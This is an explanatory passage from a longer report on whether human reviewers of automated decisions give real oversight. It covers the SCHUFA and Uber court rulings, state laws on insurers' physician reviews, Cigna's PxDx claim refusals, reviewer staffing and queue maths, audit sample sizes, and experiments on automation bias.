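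The Court concluded that producing a score is an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. As Rijo points out, this brought credit agencies as well as lenders under Article 22. It also makes a loan officer's signature a much weaker defence, because the automated decision may have happened before the file reached the officer. Workday's argument that employers remain in control of hiring resembles SCHUFA's, although the American lawsuit concerns discrimination law.

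The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. A bank that treats the score as one factor among several, and regularly lends to people with poor scores, probably does not draw strongly on it. The ruling's effect is less clear for a bank whose officers read every file carefully and still nearly always agree with the score.

### Why Uber's reviewers did not convince the court

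Unlike SCHUFA, Uber could point to human review by its own staff. Four drivers had lost their accounts after the company accused them of fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes how software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then took the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond those the software provided. The two employees also had to agree, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the case at first instance. The lower court accepted that people had taken the decisions.

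The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023 for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber said its team in Kraków investigated each case by hand, but that the company did not show this was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court decided differently for the fourth driver because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made real human involvement plausible.

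Uber's process looks better on paper than many, with two reviewers instead of one and written instructions to consider other evidence, but the protocols only described what the staff were supposed to do. The court held that Uber had failed to show that its reviewers had considered the three files, without finding that they had ignored them. An organisation that reviews cases properly but keeps poor records could lose in the same way.

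The interview helped Uber because it showed that a reviewer had taken action in that driver's case. It also gave the driver a chance to supply facts that the software lacked. But an interview does not guarantee genuine review, since an employee can hold one after making up their mind. It is also not always necessary. If GPS records prove that a driver did not take a detour the software flagged, a reviewer can clear the driver without a conversation.

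The court limited the right to an explanation of the software's logic to solely automated decisions, so Uber did not have to give one to the driver it had interviewed. Metikoš criticises this narrow reading because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes.

In August 2026 the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions between 2018 and 2022. The case arose from complaints by French drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator, the AP found that no human was involved when Uber suspended drivers suspected of fraud, or when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. Uber disputes this, Sterling reports for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company says that it never automated permanent removals, that suspensions for suspected fraud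 were usually brief, and that it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and there is no final court decision yet, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

Even if Uber is right about permanent removals, the complaint about suspensions remains. A suspended driver stops earning immediately, whatever a reviewer decides later. Uber's best counterargument is that a suspected fraudster could do further damage while waiting for a review. That may justify a quick suspension in some cases, but it doesn't mean that a person made the decision.

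### What American states require of insurers' doctors

Some American states go further than data protection law by specifying which professional must take the decision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers to let software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, may make that judgment. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers can still use AI, but the AI may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

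California already allowed only competent clinicians to refuse requests for treatment, and SB 1120 adds what the clinician has to consider, so a signature alone is not enough. An eye surgeon with no knowledge of cancer treatment could not properly refuse chemotherapy, and neither could a cancer specialist who had not looked at the patient's history.

The law sets no minimum time for a review, and it lets the doctor see the software's recommendation before forming an opinion. A doctor who signs without reading the history breaks the law, but the signature looks the same either way. State regulators can inspect the software and may find that it ignores individual circumstances, but they would need evidence about the reviews themselves to find out whether doctors do too.

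Other states word the duty differently. Nebraska prohibits using an AI algorithm as the sole basis for refusing care as medically unnecessary, but a doctor's brief involvement might satisfy that rule. Arizona requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using automated systems to make such a refusal "wholly or partly". Arizona's wording comes closest of the three to requiring genuine review because it covers how the doctor reaches the decision. It is also difficult to enforce, because a regulator cannot see whether a doctor's judgment was independent.

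These laws leave large gaps. Like the insurers' 2025 pledge, they generally cover only refusals on medical grounds. State insurance law also does not apply to the health plans that many large employers fund themselves, which fall under federal law. Congress is considering AI legislation, as KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) notes, and a federal law could strengthen or replace the state rules.

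### Reviewers who are hard to classify

A reviewer may agree with the software 99 percent of the time because the software is right 99 percent of the time. The review is still genuine if the reviewer considers each case and would notice the exceptions. None of the legal tests requires a reviewer to disagree, and overturning more refusals would, if anything, make the decisions worse.

Such a review may still not be worth the money. At the $20 per review assumed in the earlier example, the organisation spends $2,000 to find each mistake, even if the reviewer misses none. That equals the loss assumed there for one wrongful refusal of benefits, so the review would only just pay for itself. It would not pay for itself for mistakes that cause smaller losses, such as wrongly refusing a store card. An organisation in that position might do better to accept that its refusals are solely automated,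 tell people so, and spend the money on handling complaints well, though this works only if people who were wrongly refused do complain.

A reviewer who sees only cases above a threshold is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what happens to the cases below it. A letting agency's software might refuse tenants who score below 60 and pass the rest to a manager. Every refusal below 60 is solely automated, however carefully the manager reviews the other files. This is true even if the manager chose the threshold, because the software still evaluates each tenant.

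Suppose a benefit agency scores claims for risk, pays those below 60 and sends the others to an official. A person then decides every refusal, much as in Canada's immigration system, with the same worry that a flag makes officials suspicious. By the logic of SCHUFA, if officials nearly always refuse flagged claims, the flag could itself be the decision. After SCHUFA, this kind of selection became a practical problem for the Dutch government, which uses software to select tax returns and benefit claims. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) responds to the government's request for advice.

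A reviewer may also consider only some of the candidates at a stage. For example, a hiring manager might start at the top of a ranked list of 200, read 50 applications with care and pick ten. Because the ICO looks at the decision about each candidate separately, the 40 rejected candidates whose applications the manager read would have received a genuine review, but the 150 further down would not.

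The employer could reasonably object that hiring is a comparison, and that a manager who has found ten excellent people for ten jobs has no reason to keep reading. But the other 150 applicants are then refused because of the software's ranking. If the manager had picked the 50 applications at random, no software would have judged the rest, so those refusals would probably not be automated decisions in the ICO's sense. A refusal can therefore fall outside the rules on automation even though nobody has read the application. The law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge predicts that employers with many applicants will often find it impractical to review everyone, and that many will accept that their decisions are solely automated and provide the safeguards.

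### What records can prove

The ICO tells organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision. The obvious records are the time spent on each case, the override rate (the share of recommendations that reviewers change) and the reviewers' notes. None of these can prove that a review was genuine, though any of them can reveal that it was only a formality.

The time a reviewer spends on a case is most informative when it is very short. Nobody can consider a medical history in a few seconds, which is why it caused such concern when doctors at the insurer Cigna reportedly approved refusals in batches. But some checks need only ten seconds, such as confirming that an applicant for a driving job has no licence. A long time is weak evidence of careful review, because the file may have been open while the reviewer was away.

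Average review times can hide how little attention most cases get. If a reviewer spends five seconds on each of 95 cases and twenty minutes on each of the other five, the average is about 65 seconds. A manager who sees only this average might think every case got about a minute's attention, when 95 got almost none. The organisation should look at the spread of times and compare them with the length and difficulty of the files.

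The override rate depends on the software as much as on the reviewer. Suppose the software is wrong in 1 percent of its refusals. A perfect reviewer will change 1 percent of them, while one who approves everything will change none. But in a batch of 100 refusals, there is a 37 percent chance that the software made no mistakes (0.99 to the power of 100), and then both reviewers will have an override rate of zero. In a batch of 500 the chance falls to 0.7 percent, so a reviewer who changed nothing almost certainly missed something. To make this calculation, the organisation has to estimate the software's error rate separately, for instance by auditing a random sample.

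A healthy-looking override rate can mislead too. A reviewer who changes 1 percent of refusals at random has the same rate as the perfect reviewer, but will usually correct none of the mistakes. This could happen if managers set a target for overrides, since changing a few borderline cases is easier than reading all the files. A high rate may only mean that the software is bad. The rate for refusals also has to be kept separate from the rate for approvals. Otherwise a reviewer who often turns approvals into refusals, and never does the reverse, will look independent while protecting none of the people the software refuses.

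An organisation can learn more by planting some recommendations that it knows to be wrong. If it plants ten, a reviewer who normally catches half of such mistakes has only about a one in a thousand chance of missing them all. This tests the reviewer directly, however often the software errs. The planted cases have to resemble real ones, because reviewers may spot an absurd mistake and still miss an ordinary one. The organisation also has to make sure the test harms no real applicant.

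A reviewer's note is most useful as evidence of genuine review when it mentions something that the software did not supply. "Income fell because of parental leave; used normal salary" shows that the loan officer opened the payslips and knew the rule. "Reviewed file, agree with recommendation" could appear under any refusal, and reviewers can paste in standard phrases like it. They can also write their reasons after someone complains, so it matters when they wrote the note. Even a detailed note is weaker evidence than it used to be, because a language model can produce one from the file in seconds. A bank could check by giving a sample of the files to a second officer, without the software's recommendation or the first officer's note, and comparing the decisions. If the second officer approves loans that the first one refused, the bank at least knows which files to reopen.

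## How many reviewers a caseload needs, and what happens with fewer

None of the legal tests for human review sets a minimum time per case, yet time largely determines how many reviewers an organisation has to employ. The number it needs is

*reviewers = cases × minutes per case ÷ working minutes per reviewer*

with all the figures covering the same period. Suppose an agency refuses 3,000 claims a month and each takes ten minutes to check. That is 30,000 minutes of work. If a reviewer can spend 120 hours a month on files, or 7,200 minutes, the agency needs slightly more than four reviewers, so it has to hire a fifth or let some of the work slip.

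The sum also works in reverse. Even an outsider who knows how many cases a team decided and how many people were on it can calculate the most time each case could have received on average, without observing any reviews.

### Cigna's 300,000 refusals

In March 2023 ProPublica published an investigation with The Capitol Forum into how the American health insurer Cigna refuses some claims. Cigna's software, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the diagnosis is not on Cigna's list for that procedure, the software marks the claim for refusal and one of Cigna's doctors signs off. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

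At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 refusals would take 100 hours, which one doctor could complete in less than three weeks. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours. A full-time reviewer works about 300 hours in two months, so Cigna would have needed about 83 reviewers who did nothing else.

The five minutes are an assumption, and the number of reviewers needed is proportional to the time per case. Two minutes per case would require 33 reviewers and ten minutes would require 167. An organisation also has to use the average time, not the time a typical case takes. If nine cases in ten need two minutes and the tenth needs half an hour, the average is 4.8 minutes, which requires 80 reviewers. A manager who planned for the typical case would hire only 33.

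The 1.2-second figure comes from documents that Cigna has not published, but the doctors' individual totals also suggest very short reviews. A spreadsheet seen by the reporters shows one medical director with 121,000 PxDx cases in two months, another with more than 80,000 and a third with more than 63,000. Former Cigna doctors said that these were all refusals, and the company did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Even if the first director had spent all 300 working hours on these claims, he or she would have averaged less than nine seconds on each. One former doctor described signing off 50 at a time in ten seconds.

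Alan Muney, who led the team that built the system, told ProPublica that having doctors check each refusal by hand would be inefficient and would mean hiring many more medical directors. Former executives said an ordinary refusal, which goes through a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it made more sense to pay for cheap tests than to refuse them.

Cigna's own figures for one test can be used to check this argument. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated that it would refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refusal, so a review costing several hundred dollars would have cost more than it saved. But if a doctor's time costs $150 an hour (an invented figure), a five-minute check costs $12.50, less than a tenth of the saving. Cigna could therefore have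 paid for a short check of each file for this test and still saved money, even if its usual procedure was too expensive.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna says that it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as vitamin D tests and chemical peels. The check happens after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of it. Doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a refused claim, and they can resubmit it with a corrected diagnosis code or appeal. According to the company, the software pays 94 percent of the claims it checks automatically, and its refusals make up less than 1 percent of all Cigna claims.

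If the 94 percent approval rate also held in the two months that ProPublica examined, the 300,000 refusals came out of roughly 5 million claims. Checking all of those claims by hand for five minutes each would have taken about 1,390 reviewers, while checking only the refusals would have taken 83. Automating approvals therefore saved most of the labour, which supports the case for automating them and keeping people for refusals.

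Cigna also insists that PxDx is simple sorting technology. It described PxDx as neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm (Cigna, 2023), and in court it again denied that PxDx is an algorithm (Cigna, 2025). This distinction makes little difference to the patient, since a short list of codes can leave out relevant facts just as a complex model can.

The more important disagreement is over whether doctors review the claims. Cigna says that its medical directors review those where the codes don't match. Muney told ProPublica that PxDx claims are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and a doctor who averages 1.2 seconds per claim cannot have opened the file. Cigna compares its process with Medicare's, but ProPublica points out that the automatic checks in Medicare and Medicaid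 reject wrongly coded claims and do not refuse payment on medical grounds.

Giving reviewers more time would not have corrected every mistake. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor with bone pain, received a PxDx refusal for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor, who had evidently looked at his records, upheld the refusal because they showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

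### The lawsuit against Cigna

Two Cigna members sued the company in California in July 2023, Healthcare Dive reported. The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), by then on behalf of six members, alleges that Cigna promised that a medical director would make decisions but let software make them. It takes the figures of 300,000 refusals and 1.2 seconds per case from ProPublica, so it does not independently confirm them.

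One of the original plaintiffs, Suzanne Kisting-Leung, had received a $198 bill for an ultrasound that Cigna called medically unnecessary. Cigna replied that it had not used PxDx to refuse her claim or those of two other plaintiffs (Hilton, 2024, *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*). The judge accepted this and held that the three could not sue over PxDx (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). Their mistake is understandable, since a letter calling a procedure medically unnecessary does not show whether that conclusion came from a doctor or from a list of codes.

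In the same March 2025 ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because none of the six had alleged enough facts to support them, but he allowed them to try again. The other claims continue under federal benefits law and California's unfair competition law.

In August 2026, the two remaining plaintiffs and Cigna filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) asking the court for slightly later deadlines. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses. The new timetable gave the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to argue that the case should cover other members, with the last filing on that question due in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November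 2027. Another proposed class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. Neither court has decided whether Cigna's doctors reviewed claims properly.

### Why a fully occupied team falls behind

The staffing sum gives the number of reviewers who can keep up on average. But cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others, so a team with exactly enough people will have a growing pile of files. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer, cases arriving at random and reviews of varying length,

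*average time to completion = review time ÷ (1 − utilisation)*

where utilisation is the share of the reviewer's available time that the work takes up. Time to completion includes both the wait and the review itself.

If a benefit appeal needs two hours of reading and the reviewer is busy 80 percent of the time, the average appeal takes 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 working hours to complete, a bit more than a day. At 95 percent, it takes 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 working hours, a full week. The completion time quadruples even though the workload rises by less than a fifth. At 100 percent, the formula has no finite answer because a reviewer with no spare time never catches up after a busy day.

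Large teams do better than this. If 83 people take files from one shared queue, one of them is nearly always about to finish, so reviewers can be busy 95 percent of the time while files wait only briefly. But a team of any size will fall behind if its files need more hours than its reviewers have.

A team with too few reviewers can let people wait longer, spend less time on each case or leave some cases unreviewed. The table shows what each choice would mean for 300,000 refusals in two months, assuming a proper review takes five minutes.

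| Reviewers | Backlog after two months, at five minutes per case | Time per case, if the team reviews everything | Share of refusals reviewed, at five minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 84,000 | 3.6 minutes | 72% |
| 20 | 228,000 | 72 seconds | 24% |
| 3 | 289,200 | 11 seconds | 4% |

With 60 reviewers, the backlog would reach about half a million files after a year, and a new case would wait nearly five months. Managers have a strong reason to avoid such delays, because claimants complain about them and regulators often set deadlines. Shorter reviews are much harder to notice, because every file still carries a signature and the claimant receives the same letter.

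How much a delayed review hurts depends on whether the refusal applies in the meantime. If the refusal takes effect only after the review, a backlog leaves claims undecided, which inconveniences both the organisation and the claimants. When the refusal already applies, only the claimant has a reason to want the review done quickly.

### Whether haste favours refusal or approval

The best-known evidence on rushed reviewers comes from patent offices, and it suggests that they approve too many applications rather than refuse too many. American patent examiners get about 19 hours per application on average, and less each time they are promoted. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. With less time, the examiners scrutinised applications less and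 granted more of them, and the extra patents were of below-average quality.

This is a natural experiment, in which ordinary rules change people's circumstances in a way that researchers can use like a trial. It is imperfect because a promoted examiner also has more experience and may have less supervision. But the direction of the effect makes sense, because American law entitles an applicant to a patent unless the examiner finds a reason to refuse it. Finding a reason requires searching through earlier inventions, and an examiner who runs out of time to do so has to grant the patent.

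Courts provide a similar case. From 2002, a surge of immigration appeals affected two of the American federal appeals courts much more than the others. Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, found that judges in those two courts became less likely to overturn lower courts' decisions in unrelated civil appeals. Confirming a decision usually takes less work than explaining why it was wrong.

Both findings suggest that rushed reviewers tend to choose whichever outcome takes the least effort. For a patent, that is approval. When software has already prepared a refusal, it is confirming the refusal with a click, since approval means opening the file and finding a reason to disagree. Neither study examined that setting, but Cigna's history fits the inference. Before the company added the nerve test to the PxDx list, it paid every claim for that test without looking at the file, because review cost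 too much. Doctors' time was scarce before and after the change, but the shortage led to approvals before it and refusals after it.

An organisation can use this effect to protect people. If a claim counts as approved unless a reviewer refuses it by a deadline, a shortage of reviewers will lead to too many approvals instead of too many refusals. Whether that is better depends on how much a wrong approval costs. Approval by default would suit a claim for a $350 blood test better than a $50,000 claim suspected of fraud.

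### What happened when the work doubled at a software company

The most detailed recent figures on overloaded reviewers come from software development, where no applicant or claimant is involved. Programmers commonly have a colleague review each change to a program before adding it. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized company told engineers to double their output within a year using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

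The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The company adjusted in all three ways. The share of changes that people reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer than comparable changes to get from the first human review to acceptance.

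The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after the increase, but approved twice as many without comment afterwards. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give, and most of the additional changes received less of it. A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since a careful reviewer may find nothing to say. But the share of changes that received comments fell by almost half, and a sudden improvement in the code is an unlikely explanation.

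The results are also a good argument for automation, because the share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise even though people were reviewing less. Over the same period, the share of changes checked by AI reviewers rose from about 19 to 84 percent, and these reviewers may have caught what people missed. He and colleagues caution that their measures would overlook many defects and any slow decline in quality. A company may also notice a faulty program when it crashes or annoys a customer, but it may never learn of a wrongful refusal if the person goes away without complaining.

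### Spending review where it matters

The main objection to this staffing calculation is that not every refusal needs review. If most refusals are plainly correct, 83 reviewers would spend nearly all their time confirming them, and the organisation would do better to concentrate on the doubtful ones. Cigna makes a version of this argument when it says, as PBS reported, that automation gives its medical directors time for more complex reviews.

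The cheapest way to choose cases for review is to wait for appeals. Cigna estimated in one document that 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. That would be 15,000 appeals from the 300,000 refusals, and even at half an hour each, they would need only 25 reviewers. But refusals that nobody appeals would go unreviewed, and former Cigna employees told ProPublica that the company knew many patients would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than go through an appeal.

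Software can instead rank refusals by how likely they are to be mistaken, so that reviewers start with the most doubtful ones. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) proposes doing this to find discrimination. The method takes a rejected candidate's data, replaces details such as sex, race and age with those of the favoured group, and runs the scoring software again. If the candidate would now pass, Barach counts the candidate as harmed. Cases with larger changes in score are ranked higher.

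In a test on 14,653 records, about 130 (0.9 percent) were harmed candidates. The top 5 percent of the list contained 55 percent of them, so a reviewer would have read about 730 cases to find about 70 harmed candidates. That is about one in ten, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in a random selection. Finding 80 percent of the harmed candidates would have required reading 34 percent of the list, and finding 90 percent would have required reading 54 percent.

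These are simulated results. The records come from an American census dataset, and an income above $50,000 stands in for success in a job application. Barach trained the scoring model, and no human reviewer took part. The test is also partly circular, because the same calculation ranks the candidates and defines who was harmed. The test cannot show that reviewers would agree with the list. The method would also miss wrongful refusals that had nothing to do with sex, race or age.

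Even so, we can roughly estimate what a good ranking could achieve. Suppose 1 percent of Cigna's 300,000 refusals were wrongful, and a ranking of medical claims worked as well as Barach's. Reviewing the top 5 percent for five minutes each would take about four people instead of 83. They would find 1,650 of the 3,000 wrongful refusals and miss the other 1,350, which would be among the 285,000 refusals that nobody read.

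### Letting software decide only where an audit supports it

Reviewers can use a ranking to decide where to begin, but not where they can safely stop. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes a method for deciding where to stop when reviewing payments. A fraud team can let software approve or block a payment, or send it to an analyst. Under Deng's method, people check a random sample of past cases, and the software may decide alone only in the range of scores where the sample shows that its mistakes are rare enough. Analysts handle the rest.

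Deng tried the method on three public datasets, covering online purchases, European card payments and blockchain transactions. Deng simulated the audits by revealing the correct answers, which were already in the data, only for the sampled cases and after a delay. Analysts would still have had to review 24, 46 and 43 percent of cases respectively, including the audits.

Auditing more cases sometimes reduced the total work. In one set of runs on the online purchases, people reviewed 27.0 percent of cases in total when 5 percent were audited. Raising the audit to 10 percent lowered the total to 23.2 percent, because the extra evidence let the software decide more cases alone. At 30 percent, the audits themselves added so much work that the total rose to 37.6 percent.

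The averages also understate the review needed in busy periods. For card payments, people would have had to review 46 percent of cases on average, but all of them in the worst 5 percent of periods. A bank that hired only enough analysts for the average would face the overload described by the queue formula during those periods.

The evidence supported automatic approval in all three datasets but automatic blocking in only one, the blockchain transactions. Deng allowed up to 5 percent of blocked payments to be legitimate, so the standard was not especially strict. In the other two datasets, every payment the software would have blocked had to go to a person.

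### How large a sample has to be

Deng's method relies on a formula that any organisation can use. If an audit finds no mistakes at all, the number of cases needed to be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below a limit *α* is

*n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − α)*

For a limit of 1 percent this gives 299 cases. At five minutes each, checking 299 randomly chosen refusals takes about 25 hours, a thousandth of the time needed to check 300,000. An organisation that says it cannot afford to review all its refusals can therefore still afford to find out how often they are wrong. (Deng's own requirements are stricter, because the method tests many score ranges repeatedly and allows for old evidence going out of date.)

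A pilot in Utah reduces human review in stages as evidence builds up. Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been allowed to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, the physician reviews decisions after they are made, and after that checks a weekly sample.

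Even if 100 prescriptions contained no mistakes, the error rate could still be almost 3 percent by the formula. After 500 without a mistake, the limit would fall to 0.6 percent. For acne creams, 100 correct prescriptions may well be enough to justify checking only a sample from then on, since a mistake will usually cause little harm and the patient can see a doctor. They would be weak evidence for letting software refuse cancer treatment. Checking the first 100 patients is also a small workload for one physician. An insurer that put 300,000 claims through a new system in its first two months would have no such period in which people could check everything.

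### Why the sample has to include refusals

The Utah checks, as Becker's describes them, concern prescriptions, so if the AI wrongly turned a patient away, the physician would have no prescription to examine. That may matter little in this pilot, because the patient can still go to a doctor in the usual way. In insurance or benefits, a check limited to approvals would miss the people harmed by refusals. It would also encourage the organisation to tighten its rules, since every mistake the check found would be an approval that should have been a refusal.

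Sampling from all decisions is better, but it can still produce too few refusals. If PxDx pays 94 percent of claims, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 60 refusals. If 1 percent of refusals are wrongful, the auditors will most likely find one or none. They would need to sample about 5,000 claims to get 299 refusals. Drawing a separate sample from the refusals alone takes much less work.

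The sample also has to be random, even if the organisation ranks cases for its other reviews. Reviewers who read only the top of a list cannot discover that the ranking overlooks a whole type of mistake, such as mistakes about patients whose rare diagnosis is missing from the insurer's codes. Their results will look good because they keep finding errors in the cases the software ranked highest. Deng's method therefore requires random checks on cases that the software would otherwise decide alone.

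If an insurer audits 299 of its 300,000 refusals and finds three wrongful ones, it can estimate that about 3,000 of the total are wrongful. With so few mistakes in the sample, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 600 to 8,700. The insurer still does not know who the other patients are, but if all three refusals had the same missing diagnosis code, it can search its records for everyone else with that code and pay them without waiting for an appeal.

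## Whether reviewers catch the system's mistakes

Even an organisation with enough reviewers to read every refusal will leave some mistakes in place, because reviewers don't always notice them. Suppose that software refuses 1,000 benefit claims and that 200 of these refusals are wrongful. Reviewers look at all 1,000. They reverse 30 percent of the wrongful refusals, but they also mistakenly reverse 5 percent of the 800 correct ones. (These figures are invented.)

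The reviewers reverse 60 of the 200 wrongful refusals. They also reverse 40 correct refusals, so the total number of wrong decisions falls only from 200 to 180. The agency's managers see 100 reversals and may conclude that the reviewers are doing well.

### What more reviewers can and cannot fix

The same calculation works for any team. If software refuses *N* cases and a share *w* of the refusals is wrongful,

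*wrongful refusals corrected = N × w × v × d*

*wrongful approvals created = N × (1 − w) × v × f*

where *v* is the share of refusals that reviewers look at, *d* is the share of wrongful refusals they reverse when they look (the detection rate), and *f* is the share of correct refusals they reverse by mistake.

Hiring more people raises *v*, but in the example *v* is already 100 percent, so a reviewer has looked at each of the 140 remaining mistakes and approved it. Extra staff can reduce that number only by raising the detection rate, for instance if reviewers had been missing mistakes because they were rushed and now have more time.

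| Situation | Wrongful refusals corrected | Wrongful refusals left | Wrongful approvals created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers look at half the refusals | 30 | 170 | 20 |
| Reviewers look at all the refusals | 60 | 140 | 40 |
| They look at all and detect 60 percent of mistakes | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| They look at all, but only 10 refusals are wrongful | 3 | 7 | 50 |

An agency could also use its extra staff for a second review. If a second reviewer checked the 900 remaining refusals and again caught 30 percent of the mistakes, that would correct another 42 and leave 98, but it would also add 38 wrongful approvals. This assumes that the two reviewers miss different things. If both trust the same score, the second will mostly uphold the refusals that the first upheld.

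The last row of the table, where the software is nearly always right, weakens the case for human review because the same reviewers correct three mistakes and create about 50. At these detection rates, review reduces the total number of errors only if more than about 14 percent of refusals are wrongful. An agency might still want review if it considers a wrongful refusal at least 17 times as bad as a wrongful approval, which is plausible for cancer treatment but much less so for a store card. Reviewers who know that the software is rarely wrong would probably also reverse fewer refusals, both correct and wrongful.

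### Why a reviewer might follow bad advice

Automation bias lowers the detection rate. Researchers divide it into errors of commission, where someone follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, where someone overlooks a problem because the software raised no alert. A loan officer makes an error of commission by confirming a refusal even though the payslips show parental leave. The officer makes an error of omission if no warning appears and they therefore never check whether the income record is complete.

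Reviewers may miss the system's mistakes for several reasons. Reading a score takes less effort than searching a file, so people use the score as a shortcut, especially when the task is complex or time is short. Green cites research suggesting that automation also weakens people's sense of control and responsibility. Software can also change what people pay attention to. In experiments with simulated court decisions, judges and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

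*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at an advertising technology company in which staff checked AI-generated video ads for errors in how the product looked. Reviewers who could see an AI checker's findings marked the product as wrong in 58 percent of scenes, while two reviewers who saw the same ads without those findings marked 26 percent on average. Taking longer did not close the gap. Very few people took part, and the researchers could not tell how many of the extra marks were right, but the result suggests that reviewers focus on what the software flags. Software that lists reasons to refuse a claim may therefore make it harder for a reviewer to see the reasons to approve it.

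*Selective adherence* means following advice more readily when it fits what one already believes. The proposed explanation is that people have little reason to check a recommendation they find plausible, and that the software makes their existing opinion look objective. Automation bias alone would leave wrongful refusals in place whoever the applicant is, but selective adherence would leave more in place against people from groups the reviewer thinks badly of. In the worked example, suppose the 200 wrongful refusals fall equally on two groups. If reviewers catch 45 percent of the mistakes in one group and 15 percent in the other, they still catch 30 percent overall, but 55 people in the first group and 85 in the second remain wrongly refused.

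People can also trust software too little, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. It tends to develop after people have seen the software make a mistake or when they have no control over it. In the model, it would lead reviewers to reverse more refusals, both wrongful and correct.

To prove automation bias, researchers have to show that people followed a wrong recommendation and would have done better without it. That requires a known correct answer, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that there may not be one when a reviewer judges whether a hiring decision is fair.

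### Experiments with biased recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen CVs. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to pick a mostly white or mostly non-white shortlist. The researchers presented their own simulated recommendations as coming from an AI system, and varied how biased the recommendations were.

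Without AI recommendations, the probability of a mostly white shortlist for well-paid jobs was 49 percent. It rose to 90 percent when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9 percent when it recommended only non-white ones. When the AI's bias was more moderate, at levels the researchers had measured in real language models, participants' choices matched the AI's almost exactly. Participants followed the extreme recommendations slightly less for low-paid jobs, where the probabilities were 85 and 14 percent.

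Participants followed the AI about as closely when it contradicted racial stereotypes as when it confirmed them, and their scores on a test of unconscious associations did not help predict their choices. Both results count against selective adherence as the explanation. When the AI favoured non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, even participants who called its recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to pick a mostly white shortlist than without recommendations.

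These are large effects, but the design made it easy to follow the AI. Because the candidates were equally qualified, a careful reader could not have found a mistake in any single recommendation by checking the CVs. The bias was visible only in the pattern of recommendations, and each participant saw just three sets. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers can pass on a system's bias without noticing, but it does not measure how often they would confirm a refusal that the file contradicts. On the other hand, the researchers excluded the 15 percent of trials in which participants chose the unsuitable candidate, and an employer cannot exclude its inattentive reviewers.

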